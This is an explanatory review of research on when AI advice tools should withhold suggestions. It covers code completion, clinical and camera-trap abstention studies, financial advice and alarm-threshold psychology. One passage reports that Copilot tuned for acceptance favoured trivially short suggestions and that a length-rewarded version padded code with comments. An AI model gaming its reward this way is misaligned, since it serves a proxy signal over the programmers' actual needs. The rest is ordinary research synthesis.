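Code assistants such as GitHub Copilot are the largest working example of this approach. They propose the next lines of code in grey text, and the programmer presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing to reject them. Each suggestion takes time to read, and programmers reject most of them. In an early study, *When to Show a Suggestion*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a suggestion is worth showing if it is likely to save more writing time than the programmer spends waiting for it and checking it. They could not estimate those times well, so they instead predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

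The study used about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. In its method, a model first uses the code so far and the programmer's responses to recent suggestions to check whether a suggestion can already be ruled out. If it can, for example because the programmer has just rejected 30 in a row, the tool doesn't generate one. Otherwise, the tool generates a suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it.

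On past sessions, the method could hide 25% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. A more aggressive setting hid 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. But that setting would also hide about a fifth of the useful suggestions, roughly 46 of the 225 or so that programmers had accepted out of every 1,000. Mozannar and colleagues did not test whether hiding suggestions would make programmers work faster.

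The programmer's state of mind did matter a great deal. In a smaller set of sessions, 21 programmers had noted what they were doing at each moment, and adding these notes raised the accuracy of the predictions from 62% to 84%. A programmer may welcome a suggestion while waiting for one but find the same suggestion a nuisance while thinking.

Commercial tools now routinely withhold suggestions that are unlikely to help. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model on what users accept. In a simplified version, the model gains 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for making no suggestion. A suggestion therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them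 at a 28% higher rate.

GitHub reports a similar change in Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which propose changes elsewhere in a file. After developers complained about too many suggestions, its May 2025 release showed 18.8% fewer and raised the acceptance rate by 23.2%. A November release cut them by another 24.5%. Other developers wanted more suggestions, and GitHub is exploring a version that adapts to each person. People can also choose to get suggestions on request. A VS Code setting keeps suggested edits collapsed until the programmer goes to them, and Microsoft (2025) describes a similar option for its Visual Studio editor.

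### Acceptance is a poor substitute for correctness

Code editors learn from whether programmers accept their suggestions because acceptance can be observed at once, while nobody may know for months whether the code was good. Mozannar and colleagues showed that this can go wrong by favouring short fragments, which are easy to accept because they commit the programmer to little. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used their model to find which opening portion of the correct solution a programmer was most likely to accept. Once the code contained a line of the solution, the portion it selected was within the first fifth of the remaining solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was only the first word or symbol.

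GitHub ran into the same problem in practice. According to *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, and found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how much accepted text stays in the program. But an early version of the new training rewarded length too much, and the model padded its code with comments.

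In medicine or lending, bad advice can do more harm than wasting keystrokes. People answering the film questions accepted the answers of an AI that was almost always wrong, so a tool that maximised acceptance would have shown all of those answers. Noti and Chen avoid this by training on outcomes, and TeamRules does so by counting wrong answers as well as acceptance. Both methods need past cases where the right answer is known. A bank knows whether the loans it granted were repaid, but usually not whether the ones it refused would have been.

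### Data about each person

TeamRules needs a record of how each person makes decisions and responds to advice. A hospital with 40 doctors would need 40 such records, and would have to show each doctor enough advice that contradicts their own judgment to learn when they change their minds. The records could also go out of date, because people change as they work with the tool.

Asking for the person's answer first removes much of this burden. Noti and Chen trained their policy on 250 people and used it on others, and its only information about each new person was their estimate on the current case. In Mozannar and colleagues' data, knowing which programmer was typing also improved the predictions only slightly. But the person must then work through every case before getting any help, so the tool saves them no time. The clinicians who read knee scans a third faster with AI would lose that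 gain.

### When silence comes to mean agreement

The face-matching participants knew that the AI's answer would appear only if it contradicted theirs, so when nothing appeared, they could infer that the AI agreed. They were right on 827 of the 846 pairs where nothing appeared. On the other 19, the person and the AI made the same mistake, and these accounted for more than a quarter of all the errors. Showing the AI's wrong answer would not have corrected them. However, someone who keeps making a mistake that the AI also makes would take each missing answer as confirmation and have less reason to look again next time.

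Silence is harder to interpret with TeamRules. A loan officer who sees no advice cannot tell whether no rule covers the application or whether the tool has withheld a rule that contradicts the officer because the officer would probably reject it. An officer who takes silence for agreement would feel reassured in some of the cases where a rule contradicts them and they are most stubborn. The tool could display the reason for its silence, but a notice that it is withholding a contrary recommendation would reveal the recommendation.

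## What people do when told that the AI has withheld its advice

A tool can remove some of that ambiguity by telling people that it has withheld its advice. Simulations of withholding assume that people who see this message decide as well as people working without AI.

Telling people that the AI had withheld its advice helped in one study and hurt in another. In Bondi and colleagues' study, people sorting camera pictures were right more often with an abstention message than with no message. In Jabbour and colleagues' study of hospital patients, clinicians who read such a message left more conditions untreated than they had when working without AI.

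### Four messages on camera pictures

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 members of the public in the UK and the US. Participants learned what camera-trap pictures look like and that an AI would help sort them but would sometimes defer. They practised on ten pictures with the AI's help, and the AI was right on nine of them. Then they judged 80 more pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present".

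All 80 pictures came from the band of scores in which the AI would pass a picture to a person, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Each participant saw 20 pictures with each of four messages. The table gives the wording for a picture in which the AI found no animal.

| What the participant saw about the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
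| "AI model predicts no animal present" | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | about 59% |

The last two figures were calculated from averages in the paper. Telling participants that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points compared with no message, and showing them the prediction lowered it. When participants saw both, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

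How much showing the AI's prediction lowers people's accuracy depends on how the researchers chose the pictures. They picked equal numbers that the AI had got right and wrong, so anyone who copied it would have scored 50%. On the pictures the AI got wrong, showing only its prediction cut accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. On the pictures it got right, the prediction added 5.1 points, so the net loss was 1.8 points. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it would have left to people, and with that mix the same two effects would give a net loss of only about 0.7 points.

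Wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good because the pictures the AI got wrong were also harder for people. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so showing its prediction could change few answers. When it was wrong, they were close to guessing and easier to sway. Showing the prediction raised agreement with the AI by 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own judgement and by 4.5 points when they were confident.

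Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took "deferred" as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder. This is a guess, because the team did not record how long people spent on each picture. If people did concentrate harder, it did not help them on pictures the AI would have mislabelled, where their accuracy was about 50% with or without the notice. The gain therefore appears to have come mostly from pictures the AI would have labelled correctly.

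The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. Pictures with no message appeared among pictures with messages, and all the participants had heard about the AI beforehand. Someone who sees a picture with no message after several notices might conclude that the AI found it easy, and relax. The 58.4% is therefore the accuracy under silent withholding, which may be lower than the accuracy of people who have never heard of the AI. The experiment is good evidence that a notice works better than silence in this task, but weaker evidence that people with a notice do better than people with no AI.

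In the workflow the team had in mind, people would see only deferred pictures. Every picture would carry the notice, so it could not single any out, and the extra care it prompted might fade within a few hundred pictures.

### Clinicians who left conditions untreated

Jabbour and colleagues did measure how people performed without AI. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. The other six came with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each of the three possible causes, and a score of 50 or more marked that cause as likely.

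The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the tool hid the scores the researchers had marked as potentially harmful and showed "the model defers to you" instead. Three of each clinician's six AI cases included at least one such score. The clinicians could prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A false negative here means leaving out the treatment for a condition the patient had, and a false positive means giving a treatment the patient did not need.

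The researchers had marked 28 of the 135 scores for the 45 patients. The table shows how clinicians decided on those 28 conditions.

| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI's score withheld, with the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |

A clinician may treat a condition needlessly if the AI wrongly rates it as likely, or leave it untreated if the AI wrongly rates it as unlikely. Withholding the scores removed almost all the extra needless treatment, but clinicians still missed as many conditions as when the tool showed mostly wrong scores. In this illness, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

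The team used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so the test was unusually favourable to withholding. Even so, withholding recovered only 5 of the 12 points of accuracy lost to the wrong scores. A tool that used its confidence to decide would also hide many correct scores and would probably recover less.

### How firm the clinical result is

The rise in false negatives is statistically significant, but the remaining gap in accuracy (55% versus 62%) is not. If the gap is real, it is larger than the five-point drop that erased the team's advantage over the AI in the 1,000-case example.

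Withholding looks better on a different main outcome, which Jabbour and colleagues had registered before collecting data: whether the clinician's diagnosis was right. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the scores shown and 62% with them withheld. But clinicians had fewer false positives when they saw the notice than when they worked alone (21% against 28%) and more false negatives (46% against 39%), although the rise in false negatives was not statistically significant. They told sick patients from healthy ones about as well, but were more inclined to say that a condition was absent.

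The order of the cases may also explain the rise in false negatives, which was about ten points in both groups. The three cases without AI always came first, and clinicians may have grown tired or hurried by the later ones. This explanation fits the rise as well as an effect of the notice does. However, on the conditions for which the AI was mostly right and every clinician saw its score, false negatives fell slightly, from 15% without AI to 13% in the group that saw every score and 11% in the group that also saw notices. Good advice may have offset some of the effect of tiredness on those conditions. A third group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have shown whether tiredness played a part.

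### Experience, training and difficulty

Clinicians who had used a clinical decision support tool before seemed to handle the notice well.

| | Clinicians | Right decisions: no AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld | False negatives: no AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used such a tool | 78 | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Had not | 181 | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% | 43% |

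The experienced clinicians regained all their lost accuracy when the tool withheld the scores, and their false negatives barely changed. This may be because people learn what a missing score means by working with such tools. But only 37 experienced clinicians saw the notice, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance because the groups were too small. The survey question was broad enough to cover older alert software as well as AI.

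The experienced group was older, included more men and had a larger share of physicians. Profession is unlikely to explain the result, since physicians as a whole benefited least from withholding. Physicians' accuracy was 62% without AI, 52% with the scores shown and 54% with them withheld. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, scored 66%, 48% and 61% in the same three conditions. False negatives rose by 10 or 11 points in both professions when the tool abstained.

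Clinicians also rated each case for difficulty on a four-point scale. The average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all scores shown and 1.27 with some withheld. The differences are small and the team did not test them, but their direction fits the idea that an abstention message makes a case look harder. If it does, that impression did not lead to better decisions. There is also little sign of extra effort in the time clinicians took, since the median for the whole survey was 20 minutes with withholding and 19 without.

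### Why the camera and hospital results differ

The number of answers in each case probably matters most. The AI gave one answer or none for each camera picture, so people saw no competing answer when it withheld its advice. Clinicians saw the notice beside the patient's other scores. Among the 23 patients with at least one withheld score, the tool withheld 28 scores and showed 41. If the tool shows a score of 90 for pneumonia but withholds the one for heart failure, the clinician has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may give heart failure less thought. Jabbour and colleagues link this to availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely if it comes to mind easily.

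One way to test this would be to hide all three scores whenever the tool's confidence in any of them is low. If false negatives then returned to 31%, the mixture of shown and hidden scores would be the cause. But this would also hide a lot of good advice, since the 41 scores shown for those patients were mostly right.

The two groups may also have understood the missing advice differently. The people sorting pictures seem to have taken it to mean "look harder", while some clinicians may have taken it to mean "nothing there". The second reading is natural for anyone used to alarms, which stay quiet when all is well. For an abstention it can be badly wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have heart failure, and the tool sorts them like this:

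| AI's output | Patients | Patients with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown, "unlikely" | 650 | 20 (3%) |
| Score shown, "likely" | 150 | 120 (80%) |
| Score withheld | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

A patient whose score is missing is more likely to have heart failure than the average patient, because the tool has already ruled it out in most of the people who are clearly well. A clinician who understood this would become more suspicious on seeing the notice, but one who took it for a weak "no" would wrongly become less suspicious.

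Expertise seems a less promising explanation, even though the people sorting pictures were amateurs and the clinicians were professionals with their own habits of diagnosis. Bondi and colleagues also gave their survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures, and the deferral notice helped both. Two people are too few to prove much, and the team expects its findings to vary with the data, the kind of tool and the user's skill.

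The two groups may also have reacted more similarly than the headline figures imply. Half of the camera pictures contained an animal, so if the notice had made people readier to answer "no animal", they would have made more mistakes on that half and fewer on the other, and total accuracy might have stayed the same. Bondi and colleagues do not report false negatives and false positives separately. The shift among clinicians is hard to see in the diagnostic accuracy figures for the same reason, and became visible only when the researchers separated two kinds of error.

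### Withholding silently or announcing it

Bondi and colleagues compared telling people that the AI had withheld its advice with saying nothing, and people did 3.5 points better when told. Jabbour and colleagues always showed a notice, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the missing score. Without the notice, clinicians who saw a blank between two scores might have missed even more conditions, or they might have assessed the unscored condition as they did before.

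Few studies have yet examined how users respond when an AI abstains, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, and some of them look at factual questions or refusals by chatbots' safety filters rather than uncertain decisions.

Withholding advice without saying so is easiest to defend when people know the rule for withholding. Radiologists in the German breast-screening study, for example, could work out what a missing "normal" tag meant. To people who don't know the rule, a blank space could mean that the software failed, didn't run on this patient, or found nothing to report. Telling them that the AI has withheld its advice rules out most of these explanations.

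A notice that the AI has withheld its advice takes time to read, and people learn little about any one case if the notice appears on most of them. It also draws attention to the cases where the AI is weakest, which could affect how much people trust its other advice.

In principle, a silent design can leave people in exactly the position of someone with no AI, as the simulations assume, but only if they do not know that the tool exists. They learn that it exists as soon as they see its advice on any case. The designers of a tool that advises on 60% of cases must therefore either tell people what missing advice means or let them guess.

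### The wording of the notice

Both teams used the word "defer", a technical term in this research. In ordinary English, people defer to someone whose judgement they respect. A clinician could read "the model defers to you" as a courtesy, or as a sign that the tool found no problem with their plan, and miss that the AI is unsure. "AI model deferred" is blunter but gives no reason either.

Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent clinicians from misreading deferrals by asking them what a deferral meant before the AI cases began. Clinicians could continue only after choosing the answer that the tool might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. They could also return to the instructions at any point. Their false negatives still rose. Either people can pass such a test and then forget what a deferral means when they face a real case,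 or misunderstanding was never the main problem. The researchers think formal training might help, but they have not tried it.

An obvious next test would be to put the explanation in the notice. Instead of "the model defers to you", the clinician might read "Heart failure: not ruled out. The tool could not reach a reliable score." A tool with enough past cases could also give the rate, which in the example above would be "30% of patients without a score have heart failure". The clinician could then use the notice as evidence, much like the single "57%" that Agarwal and colleagues showed fact-checkers on every uncertain statement.

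In the camera experiment, people who read only the AI's prediction were right 41.9% of the time on pictures that the AI got wrong. Their accuracy returned to about 50% when the message began with "AI model deferred, but". This warning was enough to stop people from following wrong predictions on these pictures, at least in a task that lasted under half an hour. Across all pictures, leaving the prediction out was still about three points better. A designer who must show every prediction, for legal or practical reasons, can get part of the benefit of withholding by adding a short label.

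### Messages that only say "look here"

If a notice helps by making people concentrate, a tool could be designed to produce that effect. Poulidis, Ge and two co-authors tried this with chess players in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Chess suits the question because programs play far better than people and anyone can check the quality of a move.

About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others it flagged the same kinds of moments as important without suggesting a move. In the rest the players had no help.

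In their own summary of the study, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues report that players did better with either kind of signal than with no help. Revealing the best move improved the immediate move more than the flag alone did. With the flag alone, players slowed down, thought more carefully and also played better on the moves that followed. Strong players got more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move from the flag alone. Novices got less out of it and often needed more explicit help. The summary gives few other figures, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

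The result supports the "look harder" explanation of the camera data, and also shows that people need enough skill to find the answer once they look. It does not transfer directly to abstention, because a chess flag appears when the AI has already found something important, whereas an abstention message appears when the AI has no reliable answer. Sometimes nobody could find one. The people sorting pictures did no better than chance on those that the AI got wrong, however hard they looked.

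A designer could combine the two ideas by flagging cases where the AI is confident and the decision matters, without revealing its answer. The person would have to think, and there would usually be something to find. But this hides the AI's best advice, which would hurt novices most. It would serve more to keep people alert than to withhold bad advice.

After the AI had revealed a best move, the chess players also made more mistakes and took longer on their next moves, when they had no help. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort and a broken train of thought. If they are right, a tool that advises on most cases and abstains on a few may cause the same problem, because each abstention comes right after a run of answers.

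Another possible explanation is that the best move for a chess program may lead to a position that only a program can handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about chess advice in general, noting that recommending the strongest move assumes the player will follow it with equally strong ones. A player who is told to sacrifice a knight, and does not see why, may be worse off three moves later than if they had played a safer move of their own.

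The two explanations have different consequences outside chess. Accepting the AI's advice on one loan application does not make the next application harder, so a loan officer would not have the chess player's difficulty of following up a recommended move. Reduced effort would carry over from one application to the next, including those where the AI withholds its advice and the officer has to decide alone.

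## How withholding changes reliance on the advice that is still shown

Withholding also affects the cases where the loan officer does get advice. In the 1,000-case example, 5% of the advice the tool shows is wrong, compared with 20% if it shows all its advice. People have good reason to follow the more accurate advice more often, but they may then miss the 30 mistakes it still contains.

### Why people should follow selective advice more often

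Suppose every case in the example has two possible answers, and the person forms a view before seeing the AI's. Suppose the AI's mistakes are independent of the person's, both among the confident cases and among the unsure ones. When the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right about 64% of the time if it advises on every case and about 86% of the time if it advises only on the confident ones. A person who sees only confident advice should therefore need much stronger evidence before overruling the AI.

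If a tool displays its confidence scores, withholding the weaker answers gives people no further reason to trust the rest, because an answer marked 95% is just as reliable either way. Withholding can justify more trust only among people who see no scores or ignore them.

People can apply similar reasoning to human advisers. Skipper's *The Humility Heuristic* proposes the rule of thumb that trustworthy people admit what they don't know. Young children seem to follow something like it. In research described in The Conversation's *Trust comes when you admit what you don't know*, they stopped trusting an adult who was confident and wrong, but kept learning from one who admitted ignorance. Palmeira and Heath's *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) found that adults see forecasters as more expert when their confidence varies more.

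This reasoning holds only if the tool withholds advice on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. A tool that withheld advice on 400 random cases would still be wrong on about 20% of the others, so users would have no reason to rely more on the advice it showed.

### Ratings of an AI that sometimes refuses

People do not seem to trust an AI's answers more just because it sometimes refuses to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States an AI's responses to 18 questions on topics such as health and law. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the answers it did give were false by design.

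Participants' ratings of how accurate each answer was and how confident the AI seemed were about the same whether or not the AI sometimes refused to answer. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they could partly tell that the false answers were less accurate. Their overall opinion of the AI hardly changed.

The participants had no reason to trust the refusing AI more, because its refusals replaced equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. An AI that refused only when it was likely to be wrong would be right more often when it did answer, and people might notice this over time. The participants also only had to rate answers, not act on them. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people did have to act, and they adopted the AI's estimate more often when they saw it less often.

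### An experiment with financial advice

Wolczynski and colleagues measured acceptance directly. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

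The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group received AI advice on all eight decisions. The other saw "No advice available" on two decisions, picked at random from the third to the sixth. In the instructions, the researchers told this second group that the AI advised only when its input would be highly valuable, and that any advice it gave was "high-confidence".

Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and it always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Advice counted as accepted if the participant switched to that option. Of 600 recruits, 455 passed the checks on attention and understanding. The table splits them by self-rated financial skill. The effort figures come from a survey at the end, and the other figures come from the last two decisions.

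| | Top 30% in self-rated skill: constant advice | Top 30%: some advice withheld | Everyone else: constant advice | Everyone else: some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Effort of dealing with the advice (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Confidence in the advice (0 to 100) | 77.7 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Final choice was a good option | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

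The "differential effects" in the paper's title are the 15-point rise among people who thought themselves skilled and the five-point fall among everyone else. The difference between these effects is statistically significant, but the fall by itself could be due to chance. People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they reacted to withholding, but their actual accuracy on the questions did not.

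The evidence for the rise comes from only 115 people, 60 of whom had advice withheld, and each made two decisions. The rise also depends on whom the researchers count as skilled. With two looser definitions, the difference between the groups was no longer significant, while with stricter ones it grew.

Withholding some advice seems to have kept self-rated experts' acceptance of the remaining advice from falling, but did not clearly raise it. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions where these experts' first choice was poor, so the advice could improve it. Before the first withheld answer, acceptance was similar in the two regimes, at 61% and 57%. Afterward, it was 67% for those who had some advice withheld and 41% for those who always saw advice.

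### Whether people tire of constant advice

Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they have to weigh every recommendation against it. Less frequent advice spares them some of that work. People who find the decisions hard get no relief, because they lose help they wanted. The survey results fit this explanation. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less effort when the AI withheld some advice, and the others reported no change.

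However, the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised the experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 points, a small part of the 15-point gap. They assumed that withholding had no other effect that differed between the two groups, so their statistical model would have missed any other cause that affected only the self-rated experts.

One such cause could be irritation. Where the selective AI withheld its advice, the constant AI recommended the other good option, even to people who had already chosen well. In the first six decisions, the constant AI disagreed with people three times on average, compared with once for the selective AI. The experts may have tired of needless contradiction, much as people respond less to alarms after many false ones. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance of advice among the 55 experts with constant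 advice, but a link could easily go undetected in a group that small.

Greater trust does not explain the result. The instructions described the selective advice as high-confidence, yet people who received it were no more confident in it than people who received constant advice. The experiment also did not test whether accepting more advice is wise, because following the AI's advice always led to a good option. People made fewer good choices when the AI withheld some of this advice. On the third to sixth decisions, 83% of their final choices were good, compared with 91% when the AI advised every time.

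### Checking advice that is nearly always right

In the 1,000-case example, a person who accepts more advice will also accept more of the 30 mistakes. Research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a reliable machine, suggests that people will also look for those mistakes less often. People monitoring a highly reliable system check it less as its failure rate drops, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which summarises Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010).

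People are partly right to check advice less when the tool withholds its low-confidence answers, because each check is less likely to find a mistake. Suppose it takes two minutes to check an answer. If the tool shows only its 600 confident answers, checking them all takes 20 hours, or 40 minutes for each mistake among them. If it shows all 1,000 answers, checking them all takes ten minutes per mistake.

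Checking advice helps only if people are much more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice. The 600 confident answers include 19 right ones for every wrong one, so a person must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to do better than someone who accepts everything. If the tool shows all 1,000 answers, the person must be more than four times as likely. The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were only 1.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. At their rejection rates, a person checking the 600 confident answers would correct at most 12 of the 30 mistakes and reject about 160 right answers.

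People should therefore accept nearly all of the confident advice in the example, unless they know something about the case that the AI does not. The best acceptance rate changes if one kind of mistake is much worse than another. For example, a radiologist might reasonably overrule several correct "normal" readings to catch one cancer.

### Rare mistakes and rare targets

People who do try to check the advice may still miss mistakes because the mistakes are rare. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the problem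 also affects trained searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners.

People miss rare targets more often partly because they become readier to say that nothing is there. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that as targets became rarer, people who labelled images missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give wandering attention as the main cause of the misses. They compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target.

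Adding more people may not solve the problem. In the labelling study, combining several people's answers usually reduced errors. But in one condition, where 10% of images had a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and the combined answers were even worse. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

A wrong recommendation resembles a rare target in a visual search, and in the example, withholding cuts the share of shown recommendations that are wrong from 20% to 5%. The comparison is inexact because someone searching a picture gets no prompt to look again, while a person judging a loan application can form their own view and notice when the advice conflicts with it. The comparison fits best when people see the AI's answer before they have thought about the case, because they then have no view of their own to check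 it against.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tested seven ways to help people miss fewer rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of trials with many targets, with feedback on the answers, led people to find more of the rare targets, and this also raised the number of false alarms. The equivalent for an AI tool would be a practice session with many wrong recommendations. Afterward, people might catch more of the 30 mistakes but also reject more of the 570 right answers.

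### What people learn when they never see weak advice

Weak advice might keep people alert by reminding them that the AI makes mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how long such a reminder lasts. They had 36 programmers each work on six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed an automatic check, or contained a defect that the check missed. The researchers had told the programmers that the check covered only basic functions.

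Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In four out of five cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. A passed check seems to have reassured them, much as a high confidence score might, although the defects in this experiment were not rare.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. Overall, participants did about as well on hidden defects after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). If a reminder's effect is this brief, a tool would have to show bad advice often to keep people alert, and they would follow some of that bad advice.

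People who see only confident advice also have fewer chances to learn which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. An abstention message shows which cases the model is unsure about, but not what it would have said or why that might be wrong. If the tool gives only a verdict, people may not know how much to rely on it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI advised people on whether someone in an image was over 21. It concludes that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength.

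This makes it hard to notice when the AI gets worse. Suppose that after a change in the economy, the accuracy of the bank's model falls from 95% to 85% on the 600 cases where it is confident. Its mistakes triple from 30 to 90. But if a loan officer working alone is right on 75% of these cases, and the officer's mistakes are independent of the model's, the two would disagree on 195 cases instead of 165, a rise that is easy to miss. The bank would learn more by checking all of the model's advice, including the advice it withheld, against whether borrowers repaid. It could then show officers the model's mistakes on cases where its advice hadn't influenced their decisions.

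## What alarms and alerts teach about thresholds

Engineers had to choose thresholds for alarms long before designers of AI advice faced the same problem. A smoke detector measures particles in the air and sounds when the reading passes a set level. A low level catches nearly every fire but also reacts to burnt toast, while a high level causes fewer false alarms but occasionally misses a fire. Researchers have spent decades measuring how people respond to detectors set at different levels. Their results are relevant to the main expected benefit of withholding AI advice, which is that people will use advice better if they see less of it and a larger share of it is right.

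### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a hospital's software watches 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are about to become seriously ill. It raises an alarm for 95% of those 100 and, by mistake, for 5% of the other 9,900. Staff get 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms are real. Most are false even though the detector is good, because well patients outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1. If 1,000 of the patients were about to become ill, the same software would raise 1,400 alarms, and 68% of them would be real.

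The share of alarms that are real is the positive predictive value:

hits / (hits + false alarms)

The equivalent for silence, the negative predictive value, is the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. In the example it is 9,405 out of 9,410, or 99.95%. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that people learn from experience with an alarm roughly what these two shares are, but not how good the detector technically is.

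Raising the threshold makes the alarms more believable, but the software misses more ill patients. Suppose that at a higher threshold it catches 80% of the ill patients and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others.

| | Alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 590 | 95 | 16% | 5 |
| Higher threshold | 179 | 80 | 45% | 20 |

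Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that false alarms often outnumber true ones, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

Designers usually choose the lower setting. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which the system reacts to the slightest deviation from normal so that it misses as few critical events as possible. In air traffic control, the result is many unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close on the en-route part of a flight were unnecessary, as were 91% of the warnings about low altitude. In one West African airspace, experts reviewed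 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and classified 313 as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024).

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable and a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of an experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, but clearly more slowly when only 25% were.

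False alarms often reduce people's responses gradually. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

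Probability matching, or responding to alarms about as often as they are real, lowers accuracy when a person can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 75 of 100 alarms are real, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 times. Someone who responds to a random 75 is right about 62 times, because they ignore some real alarms and respond to some false ones. If only 25 are real, someone who ignores them all is right 75 times, and someone who responds to a random 25 is again right about 62 times. This arithmetic treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a real alarm could lead to a death and responding to a false one takes a minute, it makes sense to respond to every alarm even when most are false.

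Manzey and colleagues examined a wider range of alarms in four experiments with 256 students. Participants played the operator of a chemical plant, placing orders while containers passed a quality check. An alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and also went off for 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, so that the alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then learned exactly how often the alarm was right.

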